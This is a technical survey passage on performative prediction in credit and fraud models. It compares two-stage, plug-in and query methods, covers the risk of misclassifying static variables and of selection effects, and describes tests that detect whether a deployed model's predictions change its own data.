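Subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't bias the estimate, because ∇log p_θ(z) averages to zero. The paper considers only constants, but ∇log p_θ(z_p | z_s) averages to zero within every group of points that share a value of z_s, so subtracting any function of the static variables doesn't bias the estimate either. Doing so removes the noise from the 97 static coordinates, which contribute to the loss but carry no information about the response.

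If Π is unknown, the method refits it after each deployment by ridge regression, which penalises large entries. The first estimates are therefore close to zero, and the early steps barely account for the response. A useful estimate takes about as many deployments as there are parameters. In simulations, the results were close to those with the true Π, although the paper contains no proof that this version converges. In a test on house-price data with three manipulable features, the method's advantage over repeated gradient descent grew with the size of the shift.

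### The two-stage algorithm

Miller and colleagues use a two-stage algorithm in which they learn the response before they optimise. They assume a location family, z = z₀ + μθ, where z₀ has a fixed distribution and μ is an unknown matrix with a row for each variable and a column for each parameter.

In the first stage, the bank learns what it needs to simulate any deployment:

1. It draws n random models θᵢ from a standard normal distribution, deploys each one and observes a data point zᵢ.
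2. It estimates μ by least squares, choosing the matrix μ̂ that minimises Σ‖zᵢ − μθᵢ‖².
3. It deploys the model θ = 0 and collects n baseline points zⱼ, which contain no response.

In the second stage, the bank finds the θ that minimises the simulated risk

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zⱼ + μ̂θ; θ).

This needs no further deployments, because adding μ̂θ to the baseline points shows roughly what the data would look like under any θ.

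Miller and colleagues prove that the excess risk is of order (d + m)/n when the performative risk is strongly convex and the loss is smooth. Here d is the number of parameters and m is the number of variables. The error in μ̂ shrinks only as 1/√n, but the excess risk shrinks as 1/n because, near the minimum, the risk grows with the square of the error in θ.

If m is comparable to d, getting within Δ of the lowest risk therefore takes about d/Δ samples. Methods that only query the risk estimate its slope by repeatedly deploying a model slightly away from the current one in a random direction and recording the loss. They need about d²/Δ² samples. With d = 20 and Δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 4,000,000 samples instead of 2,000.

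Query methods don't need a model of the response, so they can be used when none is available. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, drop the requirement that the risk be convex. Their methods need up to about d^(9/2)/τ⁶ samples to bring the gradient's length below τ. Halving τ multiplies this bound by 64, and the result may be only a local minimum.

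### Estimating only the rows that respond

If variable k is static, changing θ doesn't change its mean, so row k of μ is zero. The least-squares objective is a sum over variables,

Σᵢ‖zᵢ − μθᵢ‖² = Σₖ Σᵢ (zᵢₖ − μₖᵀθᵢ)²,

and each row μₖ appears in only one part of it. One can therefore estimate the rows for performative variables and set the others to zero without affecting the estimates. Miller and colleagues do this in their regression experiment, which has 20 static features and an outcome that responds. They estimate 20 numbers instead of 420.

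Setting the static rows to zero also improves the simulation. If those rows were estimated, they would contain noise, so static features would appear to respond. In the credit simulator, the noise would also turn the labels 0 and 1 into fractions. The simulation keeps the real relationship between static and performative variables because each baseline point contains both.

With m_p performative variables, the split reduces the number of samples needed from order d + m to order d + m_p. This is still at least d, so when m and d are similar, the number falls by at most about half. A larger reduction requires also knowing that some columns of the response matrix are zero, meaning that some parameters don't affect the response. In the credit simulator, the matrix for ten features, a label and eleven parameters has 121 entries, only three of which are non-zero.

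Static variables can also make the remaining rows easier to estimate. In the regression experiment, the outcome is

y = βᵀx + μᵀθ + noise,

where β is now a vector of coefficients. Miller and colleagues regress y on θ alone, so variation in βᵀx counts as noise. Its variance averages up to 0.2 in their set-up, whereas the true noise has variance 0.01. Including x in the regression would remove this extra variation and could reduce the number of samples needed for the same precision by a factor of about 20. This is safe because x is static and the models are random. Controlling for a variable that responds to θ could hide part of the response.

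### How the methods compared in simulations

Miller and colleagues compared the two-stage algorithm with a query method and two forms of stochastic gradient descent, running each method 50 times. Both forms of gradient descent ignore the response, but one deploys every updated model and the other collects more data between updates.

In the regression experiment, ε is the length of μ. Gradient descent reached a stable model that was close to optimal at ε = 0.01 but made no progress at ε = 100. The two-stage algorithm performed about equally well at both values, while the query method was much slower at ε = 100.

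The formula for y explains why gradient descent did so badly. The features have mean zero, so the shift μᵀθ is uncorrelated with them and retraining returns β whatever ε is. The risk of this stable model includes ½(μᵀβ)², which averages 5,000 at ε = 100, while the model θ = 0 has an average risk of at most about 0.1. However, an intercept in the model could absorb this shift, as it could in the credit simulator.

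On the credit simulator at ε = 0.0001, the two-stage algorithm needed a few thousand samples, while the query method had not fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than gradient descent, which Miller and colleagues take as further evidence that stable models have much higher risk than optimal ones. Slow convergence of gradient descent is a more likely explanation, because the response here is too weak to make the risks differ much. If the stable and optimal models both have weights of length at most 1, their data differ by at most 0.0002 in Wasserstein distance, so their risks also differ by at most 0.0002. With weights of length up to 10, the experiment's limit, the bound is still only 0.02.

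At ε = 100, no theorem guarantees that any of the methods works, but the two-stage algorithm was only slightly less accurate than before. Gradient descent improved little after about 10,000 samples, and the query method never reached a useful accuracy despite extensive tuning. However, both simulators shift the data by a linear function of θ, as the two-stage algorithm assumes.

### When the response model is wrong

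Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, examine what happens when this assumption fails. In their version of the method, the bank chooses a family of possible responses, with parameters b, that may not include the true response. It then deploys random models, fits b to the data and minimises the simulated risk.

Let e be the largest gap between the simulated and the real risk of any model. The chosen model has the lowest simulated risk, so its real risk is at most 2e above the optimum. The gap has two sources. Statistical error comes from limited data and shrinks as 1/√n in a broad class of problems. Miller and colleagues' faster rate relies on strong convexity and a correct response model. Misspecification error comes from choosing the wrong family of response models, and more data don't remove it.

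Lin and Zrnic compare the plug-in method with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error without a response model. The bandit algorithm's excess risk includes no misspecification error, but its bound shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of parameters. With nine parameters, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as much data, whereas halving the plug-in method's statistical error takes four times as much.

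They illustrate misspecification with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast. The bank wrongly assumes that the chance is 0.5 + bθ. If it tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, its estimate of b approaches μ + 0.75η. The table uses μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2.

| Forecast | θ | Squared-error risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.65 | 0.228 |
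| Plug-in, wrong response model | 0.75 | 0.219 |
| Optimal | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The wrong model still gives a better forecast than retraining. Its excess risk is 0.019, well below the 0.10 that the general bound allows.

When features are static, a response model can be very simple. One of Lin and Zrnic's examples adds b times the prediction to each historical outcome, so only b has to be estimated. Real records supply the features and the outcomes before any response to the prediction, and the model can be misspecified only in how the outcomes change.

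A simple response model can still be wrong if it ignores differences between groups. In the earlier regression, x is 1 or 3 and y = x + a(x)θ + noise. If a(1) = 3 and a(3) = 1, a bank that assumes the same response for everyone will estimate its strength as 2 and choose θ = 1. Leaving out the noise, θ = 1 has a risk of 2.5, compared with 2 for the optimal model, θ = 0.5, and 10 for the stable one, θ = 2.5. Because x is static, the bank can fix the error by estimating the response separately at each x. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse response model may misrepresent some demographic groups, and a low average risk can hide such errors.

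Their simulations include one that fits a linear model to a quadratic response, and one that assumes applicants' cost of changing their features grows with the square of the change when it actually grows faster. In both, the plug-in method quickly settled at a risk above the optimum when the response model was wrong, and approached the optimum when it was right. A query method improved slowly, and gradient descent that ignored the response soon stopped at a suboptimal model.

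The method helps less when the bank knows too little to choose a sensible family of responses. Lin and Zrnic suggest that a flexible family, such as neural networks, might help in that case if there are enough data. A more flexible family reduces the misspecification error but has more parameters to estimate. If the bank knows which variables are static, it can restrict that flexibility to p_θ(z_p | z_s).

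## How can one tell which variables respond, and what does a mistake cost?

A bank can misclassify a variable in two ways. If it treats a static variable as performative, the theorems it relies on still hold, because they allow for a response of zero. But the bank then has to meet conditions it could have skipped, such as smoothness of the loss in that variable, and it may have to estimate a response that doesn't exist. This mistake might prevent the bank from certifying a problem that retraining would solve, but it won't lead the bank to certify a problem that retraining wouldn't solve.

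If the bank treats a performative variable as static, its guarantees can be false, because the averaging argument assumes that z_s has the same distribution under every model. When that assumption fails, the bound is missing a term.

### The missing term

Let m_θ(z_s) be the average gradient, at some fixed model φ, among people with the value z_s when the bank deploys θ. Let E_θ be an average over the values of z_s that occur under θ. Adding and subtracting E_θ[m_θ′] splits the gradient gap into two parts:

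E_θ[m_θ] − E_θ′[m_θ′] = E_θ[m_θ − m_θ′] + (E_θ[m_θ′] − E_θ′[m_θ′]).

The part E_θ[m_θ − m_θ′] is the response within each group, which the refined condition already bounds by E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] per unit change in θ. The part in brackets is zero if z_s is static. If it isn't, suppose that the distribution of z_s moves by at most ε_s in Wasserstein distance per unit change in θ, and that m_θ′ has Lipschitz constant M in z_s. The part in brackets is then at most Mε_s per unit change, and retraining converges if

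E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] + Mε_s < γ

for every mix of z_s that a deployment can produce.

Using M brings back the Lipschitz condition that the split had allowed the bank to drop. The condition is now slightly stronger, because m_θ′ can vary with z_s both directly, through the gradient, and indirectly, since people with different z_s usually differ in z_p as well. In a squared-loss regression, the average gradient contains the term φx², so no finite M exists if x is unbounded. If the average gradients of any two groups differ by at most G, one can instead use G times the change in total variation, as with label shift. The gradient can then jump between groups but must still be bounded.

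The inequality also shows that a variable doesn't have to be exactly static for the guarantee to hold. If E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)]/γ is 0.6, the guarantee holds as long as Mε_s/γ is below 0.4.

### People who stop applying

A variable that nobody can change may still respond through selection. Let x be 1 or 3, with y = 0 at x = 1 and y = 3 at x = 3, and let the bank fit y = θx by least squares. If a share s of applicants have x = 3, the best θ is

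E[xy]/E[x²] = 9s/(1 + 8s).

This is 0.9 with equal shares. If deployment drives away people with x = 3 until they make up 30% of applicants, it falls to 0.79, although nobody's x or y has changed.

Treating x as static raises the loss only slightly here. On the new mix, keeping θ = 0.9 gives an average loss ½(y − θx)² of 0.297, and refitting gives 0.278. The mistake matters more for the convergence guarantee. Suppose that near θ = 0.9 the share with x = 3 falls by four percentage points whenever θ rises by 0.01. A bank that treats x as static sees that y never changes at a given x, so it computes a retraining factor of 0 and expects to finish in one round. But each round actually multiplies a small distance from 0.9 by −1.44, so retraining moves away from the stable model in growing swings. The whole factor comes from the response of x, which the bank left out. At φ = 0.9 the two groups'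 gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, and the share moves by 4 per unit of θ, so the factor's size is 4 × 1.8/5 = 1.44.

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which people respond only by choosing whether to apply. A firm screens job applicants with a classifier, and those who pass take a test that shows whether they are qualified. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes the classifier's precision, which is the share of those passing the screen who are qualified. Being hired is worth 1 to a candidate and the test costs c, so members of a group apply only if the precision for their group is at least c. If c is one half, a group applies exactly when the classifier is at least as accurate on it as rejecting all its members would be.

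The data within each group are fixed, and only the mix of groups responds. A whole group starts or stops applying when its precision crosses c, so the mix jumps and ε_s isn't finite. Horowitz and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the firm can decide which groups apply through its choice of classifier.

Selection can affect the recorded outcomes too. A bank that rejects an application as fraudulent never learns whether it was right, and commonly records the application as fraud. The recorded label therefore depends on the bank's decision, even if whether the applicant is a fraudster is static. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, reproduced this practice with over 500,000 real applications to open a bank account. In each of four rounds, they set the classifier's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of legitimate applicants according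 to the recorded labels. By the true labels, the share of legitimate older applicants wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 30%, but someone with only the recorded labels would not have seen the increase.

Pombal and colleagues also tested what happens when a model relies on features that later respond. They added two artificial features that made fraud in one group easy to detect, then made them uninformative after deployment, as if fraudsters had adapted. The best models relied on these features and neglected other useful patterns, so after the change they did worse than models that had never had the two features.

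Lin and Zrnic bound how much a mistake can raise the risk for a bank that wants the optimal model. Suppose the bank's assumed distribution differs from the true one by at most η in total variation under every model, and the loss is at most B in absolute value. The chosen model's excess risk is then at most 4Bη plus the statistical error. If the bank's only mistake is to treat z_s as static, η is the largest change in the distribution of z_s. This bound needs no Lipschitz condition, but it is loose. In the selection example, η is 0.2, so with B = 1 the bound is 0.8.

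### When changing a feature changes the outcome

Work on strategic classification conventionally assumes that the label is static. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) drops this assumption. It divides the observed features into causal ones, which affect the label, and correlative ones, which only carry information about unobserved causes. People can change both kinds, but only a change in a causal feature can change the label.

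If a classifier uses only correlative features, the response is pure gaming and the labels are static. If it uses only causal features, the labels can change, and the chance of each outcome given the features stays fixed only if these features are independent of the unobserved causes. For example, if diligent people tend to save more and repay more reliably, someone who increases their savings without becoming more diligent is still a worse risk than others with the same amount.

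Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method learns a second model that predicts what a person's label will be after they move. It uses the person's original correlative features as a stand-in for the unobserved causes. Each deployment provides new examples of people who have moved, and an optional exploration term encourages people to move to regions where the bank has little data.

They tested the method on card-fraud and spam data over ten rounds of retraining. They simulated the responses, and also the labels, because the experiment required the label each person would have after any change. The table gives accuracy after people respond.

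| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Retraining | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Anticipates new features, assumes static labels | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Anticipates new features and labels | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Same, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |

On the spam data, the method that assumed static labels would have appeared 91.2% accurate, but its real accuracy was 84.0%. The 7.2-point difference matches the 7.2% of cases whose label went from positive to negative when their features changed. Horowitz and Rosenfeld had designed one feature so that raising it helped only up to a point, and the method led people to raise it past that point.

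On the card-fraud data, much of the gain came from steering the labels themselves. With exploration, about 14% of cases changed from a negative to a positive label, compared with under 2% for the method that assumed static labels. This left users worse off, as their average benefit minus the cost of moving fell from −0.16 to −0.65.

The user must specify which features are causal, so Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the method with the wrong type assigned to randomly chosen features. Accuracy fell slowly as they added errors. With every feature's type wrong, the method was about as accurate as the static-label method on card fraud and more accurate on spam. Accuracy fell quickly when they discarded the same features instead. A bank that is unsure whether a feature is causal should therefore probably keep it and guess its type, at least if its data resemble these.

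### Responses that build up over time

A distribution map has no memory, so it can't describe applicants who adjust a little after each deployment. Brown and colleagues let the new distribution depend on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. Their sensitivity ε limits how far the new distribution moves per unit change in either. They prove that retraining converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

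which is stricter than the original condition ε < γ/β.

Their example shows why the original condition isn't enough. The loss is (y − θ)², so β = γ = 2, and each new outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + εθ. Retraining sets θ to the previous outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 2ε × (previous outcome). With ε = 0.6, the original ratio εβ/γ is 0.6, which is below 1, but the gap between successive models grows by 20% each round.

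The stricter condition is the original one applied to the distribution that eventually results from keeping a model in place. In the example, if the bank never changed θ, the outcome would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so the long-run sensitivity is 1.5 rather than 0.6. In general, the long-run sensitivity is at most ε/(1 − ε), and requiring this bound to be below γ/β gives Brown and colleagues' condition.

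Delay alone slows convergence but doesn't tighten the condition for it. Brown and colleagues also consider k groups, where group 1 responds to the current model, group 2 to the previous one, and so on. Retraining every round still converges whenever ε < γ/β. Waiting k rounds before each retraining also leads to convergence, and can take fewer retrainings but more time. In a credit simulation with three groups, the fastest group received about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the bank retrained every round, and 2.1% more when it waited.

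A performative variable that responds slowly is easy to mistake for a static one. In another of Brown and colleagues' models, a fraction δ of the population responds to the current model in each round. If δ is 0.05, the distribution has made only 5% of its eventual shift after one round, about half after 14 rounds and 90% after 45. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so a test after one round needs roughly 400 times as much data as a test of the full effect.

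### Drift from outside

To study drift that the deployed model doesn't cause, Lee and Zrnic let the unresponsive share of the data change over time:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where α_t is the share that doesn't respond and P_t is its distribution in round t. The best model for the data it induces can now be different in every round, so retraining chases a moving target. In round t, it multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ, after which the target moves by some distance Δ_t.

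Retraining can keep up if ε < γ/((1 − α_min)β), where α_min is the smallest α_t. This is weaker than the original condition. Lee and Zrnic measure success by regret, which here is the total difference, over all rounds, between the risk of the deployed model and the risk of that round's stable model. They prove that it is at most

L/(1 − κ) × (initial distance + sum of all Δ_t),

where κ = (1 − α_min)εβ/γ and L limits how fast the performative risk changes with θ. The bound follows from adding up the distances. Each round leaves at most a fraction κ of the old distance and adds the latest Δ_t.

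For example, suppose that β = γ = 1, ε = 0.5, α_t = 0.2, and P_t moves by 0.3 in Wasserstein distance each round. By another of Lee and Zrnic's bounds, the stable model moves by at most 0.2 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.1 per round. Since κ is 0.4, the deployed model ends up at most 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, behind it. This lag persists as long as P_t keeps moving at this rate, so the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the optimal model, Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that deploys two slightly different models at once. If the performative risk is convex, the method's regret over T rounds is of order d√T × (1 + the total movement of the optimal model), where d is the number of parameters.

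In an experiment on credit data, some people responded by changing the features they could modify, and the others didn't respond. When the unresponsive group's data changed randomly from round to round, regret was lower if that group's share of the population shrank quickly. When the group's data stayed fixed, regret was lower if its share remained large.

A variable is static if the model affects it for no one, so having some people who never respond does not make any variable static. If 40% of applicants never respond but the rest change all their features, the overall distribution of every feature can depend on the model. None of the recorded features is then static, and the loss must still be smooth in all of them.

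In Lee and Zrnic's model, drift in P_t moves the target but can't raise the retraining factor above εβ/γ, provided the curvature stays at least γ. Drift in a static variable can raise the factor, because it changes how much weight each group's response gets. In the regression where x is 1 or 3 and y responds with strength 3 at x = 1 and strength 1 at x = 3, the retraining factor is 3/(1 + 8s), where s is the share of people with x = 3. With equal shares, the factor is 0.6. If a recession reduces the share with x = 3 to 20%, the factor rises to 1.15 and retraining diverges, even though neither group's response has changed. The condition E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] < γ therefore has to be checked again whenever the mix changes, whatever the cause.

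### Comparing data across deployments

Comparing the distribution of z_s before and after the bank changes its model can't separate the model's effect from outside drift. The result also depends on which periods one compares. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with a normal variable whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. Comparing the first half of the data with the second half gives a difference in means of only about 5. Comparing shorter periods at the two ends would give a difference closer to 10 but use less data.

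They also point out that in real data one rarely knows when a change happened, so one can't check a detector's alarms. Better accuracy after retraining doesn't confirm an alarm either, since fresh data can help for other reasons.

Switching between two models several times, in random order, gives a better comparison because a trend or a recession is unlikely to follow the same pattern as the switches. But each period must be long enough for people to respond, and slow responses carry over from one period to the next.

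The bank also has to compare z_s as a whole, not one variable at a time. It can train a classifier to guess from z_s which model a person faced. If the two models are equally common, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½ × (total variation distance). In the selection example, where the share with x = 3 falls from 50% to 30%, this probability is 60%. If a classifier reliably beats 50% on new people, z_s differs between the deployments. Failing to beat 50% doesn't show that z_s is the same, because the classifier may be too weak or have too little data.

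### Randomizing the model

If the bank assigns two models at random to different people at the same time, outside drift affects both halves equally. But the bank has to assign the models before people respond. If it waits until people apply and then randomly chooses a model for each applicant, the two halves will have the same mix of ages, incomes and credit lines, so comparing them won't show whether one of the models would have discouraged some people from applying. To detect selection or strategic features, the bank would have to assign models to whole branches or regions and tell people there which model applies to them. The number of branches or regions then limits the precision of the comparison, however many applicants each one has.

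Outcomes come after the prediction, so randomizing individual predictions is enough to test whether outcomes respond, as long as one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset built for this purpose, so they used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87).

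The effect for men was tiny, with a correlation of about 0.004. The test detected it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of effect size and sample size at which a test is unreliable. A bank that finds no response should therefore work out how large a response it could have missed, and whether the convergence condition would still hold if the response were that large.

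Outsiders can sometimes run such experiments without the firm's help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one that used a browser extension to measure how the position of search results affects clicks. Where nobody can randomize, *Performative Power* (2022) points to quasi-experiments such as regression discontinuity designs, which researchers have used to estimate the effect of an advertisement's position.

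### The checkerboard test

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for data that arrive as a continuous stream. The test is meant to detect predictions that change how often each kind of case arrives, as in the selection example. If a bank approves a certain type of loan application, for instance, more people may submit similar ones.

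The test temporarily replaces the model with a fixed pattern:

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands, and predict class 1 in every other band and class 0 in the rest, whatever the true class.
2. After a set number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions, and keep swapping them after every trial.
3. For each trial and class, compare the first and last cases to see how the frequency of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases has changed.
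4. Use a statistical test to check whether the changes differ between correctly and incorrectly predicted cases.

If predictions attract or repel cases, the changes in frequency should follow the pattern and reverse when the pattern is swapped. There is no reason to expect outside drift to do the same.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, mostly with trials of 1,000 cases. Drift strength is how much one prediction changes the weight of similar cases in the simulator. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm in two of the experiments.

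| Drift strength | Predictions repel similar cases | Predictions attract similar cases, one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The test detects strong responses reliably but can't distinguish the weakest ones from no response. Across all experiments, it raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without a response. The paper describes this rate as low, but the significance level was set at 1%, so a single alarm is weaker evidence than that level suggests.

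Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift also had little effect in the simulations, but a cluster of cases that drifts from one band into the next during a trial could cause a false alarm or hide a real response. Longer trials make weak responses easier to detect but leave more time for such drift.

ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the features, outperformed the checkerboard test when paired with a simple threshold model, except at the weakest response. But it can't distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. Another detector, DDM, raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, and it never detected the response because the feedback made the cases easier to predict.

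Gower-Winter and colleagues also added simulated responses to three real datasets. The test worked almost perfectly on the loan and water-quality data, except when the response was weakest. It failed at every response strength on the credit-card data, in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

The test is hard to use in practice mainly because it requires deliberately wrong predictions. Sending only some of the cases to the checkerboard reduces the harm but also weakens the response. The detection rate fell noticeably even when only a quarter of the cases went to a threshold model that caused its own feedback. Once that model had brought the population to a stable state, there was no change left to detect. A bank that has used its model for years may therefore see steady data even though the variables would respond to a different model.
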